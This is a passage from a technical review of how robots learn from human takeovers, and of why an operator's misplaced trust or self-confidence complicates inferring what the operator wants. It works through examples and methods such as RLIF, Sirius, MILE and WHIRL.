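Many learning methods allow for human error by assuming that people usually choose the better action but sometimes slip at random. This assumption is called noisy or Boltzmann rationality. If the slips are independent, they average out over a long enough record.

Carla's mistakes are not independent, because each takeover comes from the same belief. Inertia in trust makes this problem worse after a fault. Suppose the first robot breaks down and Carla's estimate of its success rate falls to 50%. A technician then restores the robot to 95%. Carla correctly judges her own success rate to be 90%, and with each glass she closes a tenth of the gap between her estimate of the robot's rate and the true rate. She takes over as long as her estimate is below 80%. It is still 79.3% at the eleventh glass and passes 80% only at the twelfth, so she makes 11 unnecessary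 takeovers in a row.

A learner that treats these as 11 separate pieces of evidence will become far too confident. Suppose it assumes that operators take over 70% of the time when they object to the robot's behaviour, and 30% of the time, by mistake, when they don't. Each takeover then multiplies the odds of an objection by 7/3, so 11 takeovers raise even odds to about 11,000 to 1. But one lingering belief caused all 11, so together they deserve hardly more weight than a single takeover.

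Recording more faults and repairs would not average out the operator's error, because after a repair it nearly always goes in the same direction, towards distrust. When a robot gradually gets worse, inertia produces the opposite error, and the operator leaves the robot alone for too long. The two errors don't offset each other, because the learner wrongly treats the repaired robot's behaviour as bad and the failing robot's as good.

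Even without inertia, a larger record would not separate Carla's distrust from someone else's dislike of the robot. If both explanations give every observation the same probability, the data don't change the odds between them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for people who compare pairs of options. Their choices depend on the rewards, on how much attention they pay and on a default leaning towards one option. Any set of rewards can fit the choices if the default leanings are free to vary. Adding a prior, using a larger model or passively collecting more choices can't fix this on its own.

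### People who act on false beliefs

A system that infers beliefs and preferences together can at least avoid false certainty. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one for a simple map with places to eat. In one case, a person takes a long route past a closed Noodle Shop and ends up at a Vegetarian Cafe. They may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or they may have preferred the cafe and taken the long route to avoid the temptation of the Donut Store on the direct one.

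The system calculates how well different combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and tendency to slip up would explain the person's route. What it infers about their taste for noodles depends on what it infers about their beliefs. The route is best explained by a liking for noodles if the person was sure the shop was open, but it shows nothing about whether they like noodles if they knew the shop was closed.

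Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same route. The three kinds of explanation that people found most plausible were also the system's top three, and mistaken beliefs and plain preferences ranked above resisting temptation. In another test, someone ate at the Donut Store twice and the cafe once. The system gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people who saw the same choices thought so too.

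That is good evidence that the system reasons about other people roughly as people do, but weaker evidence that either gets the answer right, because the eater was a figure on a map with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

They also observe that a few actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences. Their approach would give probabilities that Carla distrusts the robot or dislikes its behaviour, and those probabilities would depend on what the designer assumed at the start. The robot could use them, for example by keeping its route until it knew more. But it would remain uncertain about her reason no matter how many glasses she carried.

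### When even rationality is in doubt

Carla reasons well from false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't assume that the person reasons well. They divide a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R).

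Their basic theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and still produce the observed policy. The theorem holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't reveal the reward.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For Carla, these would include:

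- She wants nothing, and her behaviour is just a habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake.
- She wants to do anything except what she does, and always acts against her own wishes.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Carla's behaviour. Some explanations add almost nothing to that minimum, whereas a realistic account of her beliefs and biases would add a great deal. Worse, anyone who finds the right explanation can reverse the sign of its reward and make its planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, but in it Carla wants the opposite of what she really wants.

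These results depend on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are much longer than the absurd ones. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone.

If we assume that people act sensibly on what they believe, we can easily rule out the implausible idea that operators always act against their own wishes. But this assumption does not help us distinguish Carla from an operator who dislikes the robot's behaviour, because both act sensibly on what they believe. Both are also ordinary explanations for a takeover, so neither can be dismissed as implausible.

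Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example of this milder problem. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites, and in both cases Alice acts rationally on her estimate of Bob's hand.

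### Modest assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let a learner infer the rest from enough data. The glass example can show how much a learner could infer from modest assumptions.

If we assume only that operators act sensibly on their beliefs, whatever those are, and care only about broken glass and the cost of taking over, then a takeover sets a weak lower limit on how much a broken glass matters to the operator. Believed success rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so an operator who takes over at a cost of 2 must consider a broken glass worse than a loss of 2. Leaving the robot alone sets no limit, because an operator who thinks the robot is at least as good will leave it alone however much a broken glass matters.

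A stronger assumption is that each of the operator's estimates is within a certain distance of the truth. If the limit is 10 points, for example, Carla might believe that the first robot succeeds as rarely as 85% of the time and that she always succeeds. The largest possible difference is then 0.15, and her takeover implies that L is above 2/0.15 = 13.3. The same calculation for other limits gives:

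| Largest error allowed in each estimate | Loss implied by taking over from the 95% robot | Loss implied by leaving the 60% robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | No positive loss fits | At most 6.67 |
| 5 points | More than 40 | At most 10 |
| 10 points | More than 13.3 | At most 20 |
| 15 points | More than 10 | No limit |

The true loss is 20 points. With a limit of 5 points, both conclusions are wrong and contradict each other. With a limit of 10, both are right, but only by luck, because Carla's estimate was 15 points too low for the first robot and 35 points too high for the second. With a limit of 15, the learner is safe but learns little. It can infer that a glass is worth more than 10 points, but it learns nothing from the occasions when Carla did not step in.

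Still, all three looser limits have one advantage over assuming perfect accuracy. Each allows a positive value of L that explains the takeover, so the learner doesn't have to invent a penalty.

Knowing the operator's beliefs would help much more. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that people praised for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A system that knew they believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their praise to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. Similarly, a system that knew Carla believed the robot succeeds 80% of the time could explain her takeover without inferring a penalty.

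Even an accurate model of a person's beliefs may not be enough to identify what they care about. Lang and Forré treat a person's judgement as a sum over features of the robot's behaviour, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. They prove that the remaining ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what they observe vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Suppose Carla believes that the chance of breakage always rises in exact proportion to speed. Her reactions then can't show whether she dislikes speed or breakage, even if the learner has an exact model of her beliefs. The learner could separate the two only if she also saw some movements that she considered slow but risky, or fast but safe.

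### Data of a different kind

Extra data can separate beliefs from wishes if it includes a change that affects the two differently. In the glass example, changing the price of the glass separates them.

Dan, another operator, knows that the robot succeeds 95% of the time and that he succeeds 90% of the time, but he dislikes how it moves and counts that as a loss of 4. His perceived gain from taking over is −1 + 4 = 3, exactly the same as Carla's when she distrusted the first robot. With glasses worth 20, no number of takeovers could tell them apart. Now suppose that both supervise the robot with glasses of other known prices:

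| Price of the glass | Carla's perceived gain | Carla | Dan's perceived gain | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | Leaves the robot on | 3.5 | Takes over |
| 20 | 3.0 | Takes over | 3.0 | Takes over |
| 60 | 9.0 | Takes over | 1.0 | Leaves the robot on |

Carla takes over when the glass is expensive because she thinks she is the safer carrier, while Dan takes over when it is cheap and lets the robot carry anything expensive. Whether an operator takes over more or less often as the price rises shows whether they believe they or the robot is more reliable, so the learner doesn't have to ask them about trust.

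The test works because the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that took a similar approach with professional tennis players. Winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, so the researchers could use the direction of serves to infer what the players believed about their chances, though they also had to make some assumptions about the form of those beliefs.

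Such tests reveal beliefs more precisely when the conditions vary more and people are a little inconsistent. A perfectly consistent operator's choices show only which side of the threshold they are on, and many beliefs would put them there. If the operator is somewhat inconsistent, how often they take over also shows how far they are from the threshold. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) proves a version of this for an experiment with known rewards. Without noise in people's choices, a continuum of beliefs fits those choices equally well. With some noise and a wide enough range of conditions, the choices identify the beliefs, although a lot of noise can make different ways of deciding hard to tell apart in practice.

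Changing the robot is less useful than changing the price. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. But the learner must know what the person believes about each environment. Like Carla's second kitchen, a second robot gives the learner new takeovers to explain but also adds another unknown, the person's belief about that robot.

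*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tested the approach of learning beliefs first. The system uses people's actions in tasks with known goals to estimate how they think the controls behave, then uses that estimate to infer what they want in a new task. In a simulated grid, a standard method that assumed users had accurate beliefs learned the wrong rewards when users were misinformed, while this system recovered accurate ones. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this system.

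They also found that one known task was not enough. If the goal is always the same, any action can be explained by a belief that it would lead straight there. Using several tasks, or assuming that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth, reduced the problem.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. They crashed often, and played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The system inferred this and adjusted their commands to produce the movements they seemed to intend. With this help, they landed successfully much more often. This suggests that the system inferred the players' beliefs about the game accurately enough to be useful, though nobody could check those beliefs directly. The goal was always to land in a marked place, so the experiment with people did not test whether the system could learn an unknown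 reward.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result in economics. Under certain assumptions about how people choose what to pay attention to, an economist can in principle infer even mistaken beliefs from their decisions. But without already knowing people's initial beliefs, the economist can identify part of what they value only incompletely.

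Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for a practised user of a machine that doesn't change, but not just after a fault. Suppose a learner gives Carla the price test while she correctly believes that the robot succeeds 95% of the time and that she succeeds 90% of the time. She doesn't take over at any price, and the learner correctly records that she thinks the robot is better. The robot then breaks down, a technician repairs it, and Carla comes to believe that it succeeds 70% of the time. Her perceived gain from taking over is 0.20 × 20 = 4, so she takes over. A learner that still relies on the old test will again infer a penalty of more than 3 for something the robot did.

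## What current learning methods assume about the person taking over

Most robots that learn from takeovers change their policy directly, by copying what the operator did, avoiding what the operator interrupted, or both, without inferring what the operator believed. Each method still treats the operator as right about something, and so makes an assumption about the operator's trust, self-confidence or both.

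### Copying the corrections

The simplest way to train a robot from a person is behavioural cloning, which records what the person does in each state and trains a policy to do the same. A careful demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from them. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the robot act and has an expert give the right action for each state it reaches. But people steer badly when a car only sometimes responds to their steering, because the controls feel slow and they overcorrect.

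In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the expert can take full control for as long as they want. The robot drives until the expert judges that it has left the set of safe states. The expert then takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control. The robot adds the expert's actions during the takeover to its training data and learns nothing from the steps when it was driving.

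Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The car trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. With ordinary DAgger it collided once and left the road once, and with behavioural cloning it collided once and left the road six times. They acknowledge that these numbers are too small to prove much.

The method also used takeovers to estimate danger. The policy was a group of neural networks, and their disagreement measured its uncertainty. The average uncertainty at the most recent takeovers became a threshold, which was close to the best one for telling free road from occupied space. This suggests that the driver tended to take over when there was real danger. In a footnote, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues warn against using the method where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to unsafe situations.

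HG-DAgger depends mainly on the operator's self-confidence being justified. A skilled operator who distrusts the robot too much does little harm, because the robot gets extra examples of good driving. But if an operator takes over and drives worse than the robot, the robot learns to drive worse.

### Penalising whatever led to the takeover

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted robots to learn from operators who can see a mistake but can't correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn not to get that close.

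The method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, then makes the robot avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The absence of a takeover counts as approval, since 0 is the highest reward available.

In their simulations, an artificial operator took over according to this rule:

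P(takeover) = 0.95 if Q_ref(operator's action) > Q_ref(robot's action) + δ, and 0.05 otherwise

Q_ref is the operator's opinion of what each action is worth, which can be better or worse than their skill. δ, which Luo and colleagues call the operator's "confidence level", works like the threshold in Gao and Lee's model rather than as an estimate of ability. When δ is smaller, smaller faults lead the operator to take over.

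One task was to make a two-legged simulated robot walk, with 100 as the score of a reference expert. Luo and colleagues varied the operator's skill and judgement separately:

| Operator's own score at the task | Poor judgement | Medium judgement | Good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

An operator who could barely walk the robot but had good judgement about when to take over trained it almost as well as an expert did. An expert with poor judgement trained it less well, though results in that condition varied widely. When the unskilled operator took over at random times, the score was only 19, so most of the useful information was in the timing of the takeovers.

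The method therefore tolerates low skill only if the operator is aware of it. The rule scores the operator's action and the robot's with the same Q_ref, so an unskilled operator with good judgement correctly expects to do badly and doesn't take over from a better robot. In terms of the rule from the pasteurisation plant, trust and self-confidence must both be accurate enough for the operator to tell whether they or the robot would do better.

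Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The shortfall is at most

min(shortfall of the operator's policy, shortfall of the reference policy) + δε/(1 − γ)

The reference policy is the policy on which the operator's judgement is based, γ is the discount on rewards one step later, and ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy's action differs from the operator's and from the reference policy's. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible discounted total is 100. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the last term adds 5. But the proof assumes that the operator judges actions by their true values under one of those two policies, so it gives no guarantee when the operator's beliefs about success are wrong.

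A person also supervised a real robot arm, which learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded in all 20 test trials. This shows that one real operator's timing was informative enough for that task.

### Takeovers as a sign of trust

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) explicitly treats a takeover as a sign that the operator doesn't trust the robot at that moment. Its system, Sirius, sorts training data into full demonstrations, takeovers, robot steps just before a takeover, and all other robot steps. The policy is trained to copy all of these, with different weights, except the steps just before a takeover.

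Sirius weights its training data so that takeovers make up half, demonstrations keep their original share, and robot steps make up the rest. It ignores the 15 robot steps before each takeover because they span about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time.

Suppose the data contain 100 demonstration steps, 100 takeover steps, 100 steps just before a takeover and 700 other robot steps. Each takeover step gets a weight of 50%/10% = 5, and each of the 700 other robot steps gets 40%/70% = 0.57. A takeover step then counts almost nine times as much as a robot step that the operator allowed.

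Liu and colleagues reported success rates 8% higher than those of the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. In simulation, performance fell when they treated the steps before a takeover like other robot steps, so those steps do seem to have been worse. But they used only one operator for each task, and they acknowledge that the operator's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk could have affected the results.

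Sirius requires more of the operator than HG-DAgger does, because both the operator's actions and any robot behaviour the operator allows must be worth copying. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the operator always rescued the robot in time and every task ended in success, so copying the remaining robot steps was safer than it would be with an operator who misses failures.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) explicitly state similar assumptions in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They treat human actions as optimal, interrupted robot actions as undesirable and uninterrupted ones as acceptable to the human. Their method, PVP4Real, trains a value function to assign +1 to the person's actions during a takeover and −1 to the actions the robot would have taken. It estimates the values of other actions from the states they lead to. Two mobile robots learned within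 15 minutes to follow a person or avoid obstacles, so the assumptions are good enough for at least those tasks.

Carla, the operator in the restaurant kitchen, shows what happens when they are false. In the first kitchen, she took over from a robot that delivered 95% of glasses safely, although she delivered only 90%. In the second, she left alone a robot that delivered 60%. Applied as written, the four methods would respond like this:

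| Method | First kitchen: Carla always takes over | Second kitchen: Carla never takes over |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies Carla and moves towards her 90% | Has nothing to learn from and stays at 60% |
| RLIF | Penalises the robot for every takeover | Gives the robot a perfect score |
| Sirius | Gives Carla's actions extra weight and drops the robot's steps before each takeover | Copies the robot's own steps, including those that break glasses |
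| PVP4Real | Values Carla's actions at +1 and the robot's at −1 | Has no +1 or −1 values to learn from |

RLIF doesn't copy Carla, so it could in principle find a way of carrying glasses that is better than hers or the robot's. But it has no way to identify one. If she takes over no matter what the robot does, every way of carrying glasses gets the same penalty.

### A model of the operator's decision

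Korkmaz and Bıyık went further than these methods by modelling why the operator takes over. Their method, MILE, uses the takeover formula from the last section to learn from every step, including those without a takeover.

The model first predicts what the operator would do if they took over. It assumes that they choose better actions more often:

π_H(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(a′)

Here π_H(a) is the probability that the operator would choose action a, Q(a) is the action's true value, and the sum covers all available actions. Because the operator's action isn't certain, the chance of a takeover is an average over the possibilities:

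P(takeover) = Σ π_H(a) · Φ(Q(a) − Q_R − c)

Q_R is the average value of the actions the operator expects from the robot, according to their mental model. As before, Φ is the normal curve and c is the takeover cost.

Suppose a robot can approach a jar slowly, which is worth 2, or quickly, which is worth 0. The operator would choose the slow approach 88% of the time. Let c be 1. If the operator expects the robot to go fast 90% of the time, Q_R is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the chance of a takeover is 0.88 × Φ(0.8) + 0.12 × Φ(−1.2), or about 71%. If they expect it to go fast only 10% of the time, Q_R is 1.8 and the chance falls to 19%, even if the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

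Q is unavailable to the robot, but MILE can replace its values with a model of the operator's choices. Under the assumption about those choices, the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. In the example, ln 0.88 − ln 0.12 is about 2, which is also the difference in value between slow and fast.

It trains two neural networks together. One represents the operator's policy, and becomes the robot's new policy. The other represents the mental model, which the robot discards after training. For robots that move continuously, the training minimises

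J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5

J₁ measures how badly the model predicts whether the operator takes over at each step. When the model gives a takeover a 71% chance, its error is −ln 0.71 = 0.34 if the operator takes over and −ln 0.29 = 1.24 if not. J₂ measures how badly the policy predicts what the operator does during a takeover. Training on J₁ updates both networks, while training on J₂ updates only the policy.

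Training on a step without a takeover can therefore change either network. The policy can shift to favour what the operator expected the robot to do, or the mental model can shift so that the operator is predicted to have expected something the policy already favours. The first change explains the lack of a takeover by what the operator wants and the second by what they believe, so the identification problem also arises during training. J₂ helps by tying the policy to what operators do, but only on steps when they are in control.

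### MILE and the rule from the pasteurisation plant

In MILE, the expected value of the robot's action corresponds to trust, the value of the operator's own action to self-confidence, and the cost c to the threshold.

In the formula, an operator's trust can be wrong only because they mispredict how the robot will move, for example by expecting it to move fast when it will move slowly. The formula gives the predicted movement its true value, so it can't represent someone who correctly predicts a slow movement but wrongly thinks it will break the glass.

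MILE's formula scores the operator's own action at its true value, so the model can't represent mistaken self-confidence. In the example, the operator would choose the worse, fast approach 12% of the time, but would know it was worse and so would take over in only about 12% of those cases. If Carla takes over because she overestimates her own skill, MILE can only attribute the takeover to something else.

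The takeover cost, c, doesn't come from the operator either. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it for each task, and in the simulations they adjusted it to keep takeovers below 30% of steps. If c is too low for a person, the model will predict more takeovers than occur and may attribute the difference to the person's approval of the robot or expectation that it will behave well.

MILE trained robots well despite this. In one test, a real robot arm had to put an octagonal block through a tight hole. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. A person then supervised three attempts in each round of training. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while three competing methods, including HG-DAgger and Sirius, barely improved.

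Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the same task. Each person first watched the robot make three attempts, and could then take over whenever they liked. Participants had control around 30% to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a rule that always predicted no takeover and a neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. Most participants rated the robot's improvement as adequate.

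The study supports the formula as a predictor of takeovers, but it is weaker evidence that its parts match what people think. Participants rated the robot's performance, not what they expected it to do next or how well they expected to do by hand. The mental model also started from the three attempts participants had watched, which probably made it more accurate than it would be for someone who had seen less or had outdated information.

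The simulations were an even weaker test of the assumptions about beliefs. The simulated operators took over according to MILE's own formula, and they had good mental models of the robot because those models came from 100 recordings of its actual behaviour.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume an accurate mental model and say the effect of inaccurate ones needs study. They also note that the formula depends only on the current state, whereas a real operator might wait to see whether the robot recovers.

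### What eight operators did

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of waiting matters. Eight people familiar with controlling robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The arm took about 200,000 steps, and people controlled it for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a near-perfect policy for each task and used its values to judge every action.

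Takeovers tended to come after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started getting further from it, though its individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times.

A model based on progress over the previous nine steps predicted 61% of takeovers in new data, compared with 45% for RLIF's rule. But only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened at the predicted time, compared with 11% for RLIF's rule, so most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

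This closely resembles Gao and Lee's model, in which trust can fall for several steps before the operator takes over. A learner that attributes a takeover only to the latest action would miss that earlier decline. The instructions may also have contributed, because participants were told to intervene when the robot seemed unsuccessful or was making too little progress.

The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from its goal at the end than at the beginning.

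According to these measures, the participants were often no better than the robot they were correcting. HG-DAgger, Sirius and PVP4Real would have copied many actions that were no improvement. The participants may have been overconfident, but the results don't prove it.

The main reason is that the comparison covers one action at a time and assumes every later action is perfect. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a peg against the edge of a hole and has a 10% chance of finishing the task from there, while the participant has a 70% chance. The participant's first movement may be no better than the robot's, but taking over is still the right decision because the robot would probably stay stuck.

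The percentages also ignore how much better or worse each action was. An operator who is slightly worse in 48 corrections and much better in 52 is useful. A person may also use a good strategy that the reference policy never learned, such as grasping an object from the other side, and the reference values may underrate actions unlike the reference policy's own. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often used different strategies from the trained robot.

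Nobody asked the participants how well they expected to do. Some may have known they were only slightly better than the robot and stepped in anyway because that was their job in the experiment. To show overconfidence, researchers would need to compare people's predictions of their own success with how often they succeeded from the same states. The 51.8% to 69.9% figures cover only part of that comparison, relative competence at single actions.

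Teegavarapu and colleagues designed a method, Q-OIL, to learn from imperfect corrections. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions people take during takeovers. The bonus encourages it to try similar actions, and the task reward then shows whether they work. Q-OIL keeps two estimates of value so that the bonus doesn't reward the mistakes that led to the takeover.

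This approach assumes much less about self-confidence, because the operator's actions only have to be worth trying. But it needs a separate measure of success, and the bonus fades only as takeovers become rarer, so it would persist with an operator like Carla, who keeps taking over from a good robot.

### Predicting the operator's next takeover

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers as a warning signal. Its system, WHIRL, controls a robot hand with 16 joints, and the operator presses a foot pedal to take over. WHIRL learns to predict the chance that the pedal will be down at the next step and steers the robot away from actions that make this likely.

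WHIRL compares actions by subtracting 0.4 times the predicted chance of a takeover from each action's score. An action with a 50% chance loses 0.20, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.04. WHIRL learns which situations the operator considers safe from the steps without a takeover.

Yin and colleagues keep this penalty out of the task reward because, they argue, takeovers reflect the operator's habits and available attention as well as real risk. If the penalty were part of the reward, it would also lower the estimated value of every earlier action that led towards a likely takeover. Keeping it separate limits the damage from a mistaken operator but doesn't prevent it, because the robot still avoids whatever the operator tends to interrupt, whether or not it is dangerous.

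WHIRL did better than the strongest competing method on all five real-robot tasks. For example, it picked up a cube in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 25 of 30, and opened a drawer, put an object inside and closed it in 17 of 20, compared with 12 of 20. These trials involved no takeovers, so the improvement can't simply reflect a more tolerant operator.

However, the competing method had no predictive model like WHIRL's, so the takeover penalty may account for only part of the gain. Yin and colleagues switched off only the penalty on two tasks, and the robot took longer to reach the point where it rarely needed help. This is more direct evidence that predicting takeovers is useful, although the operator knew which method was running.

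The same operator supervised every task and followed a fixed rule. They took over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or had dropped or lost its grip on the object, and returned control once the danger had passed. This left little room for beliefs about competence to affect takeovers. Yin and colleagues warn that the system reflects its operator's habits and may need adjusting for someone more or less cautious.

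*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also describes rules for when its operator takes over, because the timing strongly affected how well some methods learned. The operator controls the robot throughout the first three to five attempts. After that, the operator lets it explore on its own, even when it goes badly off course, and gives a full demonstration only after five failures in a row.

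The timing of a takeover can greatly affect how well a robot learns from it. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compared takeovers at six fixed times in a simulated drawer-opening task. With the same amount of human data, the robot succeeded 42% of the time after training on immediate takeovers and 78% after training on takeovers at step 80. An operator who distrusts the robot and steps in early may therefore teach it less well than an equally skilled operator who waits.

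### When crude assumptions are good enough

These methods work, and for many purposes that is a good defence of them. A robot that learns to insert a peg in 20 minutes is useful even if its designers misunderstood why the operator took over.

The assumption that the operator is right to step in is most plausible when the robot is still much worse than the operator. Almost any reasonable person can then see that the robot needs help, and almost any correction is an improvement. MILE's robot couldn't complete its task at the start, so its operator didn't need finely calibrated trust or self-confidence to be right to take over.

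The defence gets weaker as the robot's skill approaches the operator's. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested several methods with simulated operators of different skill. When corrections were perfect, most of the methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive. As corrections got worse, performance fell more for the methods that relied on them than for Q-OIL.

Which method looks best can also depend on what researchers assume about the operator. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations, HG-DAgger did relatively well when the simulated operator reacted to single bad actions, and another method did better when takeovers were random. The methods ranked in the same order as they did with four real people only when the simulated operator reacted to poor progress. A method can therefore succeed in simulation partly because the simulated operator behaves as the method assumes.

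Designers also need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the operator's beliefs. A falling number of takeovers could mean that the robot has improved or that the operator has come to trust it too much. Judged by takeovers alone, Carla's second robot would look perfect while breaking 40 glasses in every 100. Liu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing their robots without help.

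Even an independent success rate can fail to reveal that a learner has misread what the operator wants. In almost all of these experiments, the operator wanted only to complete the task, so there was no other preference to get wrong. If a learner misread Carla's distrust and sent her first robot on a needless detour, the detour would not lower its score on a test that counted only unbroken glasses.

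## Ways to separate the operator's beliefs from the operator's wishes

In the restaurant kitchen, changing the price of the glass would distinguish Carla, who distrusts a good robot, from Dan, who dislikes how it moves. When designers can't vary the stakes, they could instead measure what operators believe, estimate it from behaviour, change it, or ask operators why they stepped in. The closest experiments mostly involve robots that give advice, so for takeovers, several of these methods are still inferences from the models.

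### Measuring what operators expect

The simplest remedy is to ask operators how likely they think the robot is to succeed and how likely they think they are to succeed themselves. Carla would say 80% for the robot and 95% for herself, which would explain her takeovers. Dan would say 95% for the robot and 90% for himself, which would not explain his, so the learner could infer that he cares about something besides the glass.

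The answers have to be fairly accurate. If Carla says 88% when she really believes 80%, and the glass is worth 20, the calculated gain from taking over is 1.4 instead of 3. That is less than the takeover cost of 2, so the learner will wrongly infer a dislike worth at least 0.6. Frequent questions also interrupt the work. An operator in a juice plant can answer one every six minutes, but an operator can't answer one right before a collision.

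Gaze and bodily signals can be measured without interrupting the operator, but gaze is only weakly linked to trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues consider brain activity and skin conductance promising, but warn that the meaning of these signals depends heavily on the task. Even a signal that tracked trust well would not measure self-confidence.

The learner may not need an exact account of the operator's beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model will do if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and is rich enough to leave no ambiguity. Suppose an operator judges robots by their "carelessness", which is a weighted sum of speed and swing. A model with separate entries for speed and swing could replace the operator's concept, as long as it also captured how much speed and swing the operator believed each movement had. Lang and Forré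 suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

### Using trust to interpret a choice

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used a measure of trust to help infer the operator's wishes. Twenty-four students searched 40 sites in a simulated military mission. At each site, a system recommended whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected a soldier from harm but took about 15 seconds to deploy. The students rated their trust after every site, and the system estimated how much each student valued the soldier's health relative to saving time.

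The system assumed that a student with trust t, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows the recommendation with probability t and otherwise chooses according to their own values. If p is the chance that they would have picked the recommended action anyway, then

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)·p

P(reject) = (1 − t)·(1 − p)

Suppose the system recommends going in without the armoured robot. On their own, students who care mainly about time would go in without it 80% of the time, and students who care mainly about health 20% of the time. When trust is 0.2, the two groups accept the recommendation with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.36, so an acceptance favours the "time" explanation by 2.3 to 1. When trust is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.92, so an acceptance barely helps to tell the groups apart.

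A learner needed that correction in Carla's second kitchen, where she left a bad robot alone because she trusted it too much. But it would not have helped in the first kitchen. When people reject a recommendation, the factor (1 − t) is the same for both groups and cancels out, so a rejection favours the "health" explanation by 4 to 1 whatever the level of trust. In this model, people who distrust the advice fall back on their own values, whereas Carla stepped in because she distrusted the robot. To correct for that, the learner needs her estimate of what would happen if the robot carried on.

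When the system learned a student's values and adopted them, average trust was 0.65, compared with 0.42 for a version that kept its own values. Students followed 35.6 of the 40 recommendations instead of 28.2. Their results, a weighted combination of health and time saved, did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues did not include a version that learned values without using trust, so the experiment supports adapting to people's values but doesn't show that measuring trust improved the estimates of those values.

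### Treating trust as a hidden state

A robot can also estimate trust without asking. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, an extension of their paper *Planning with Trust*, had a robot arm clear a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object by hand. The team scored points as follows:

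| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
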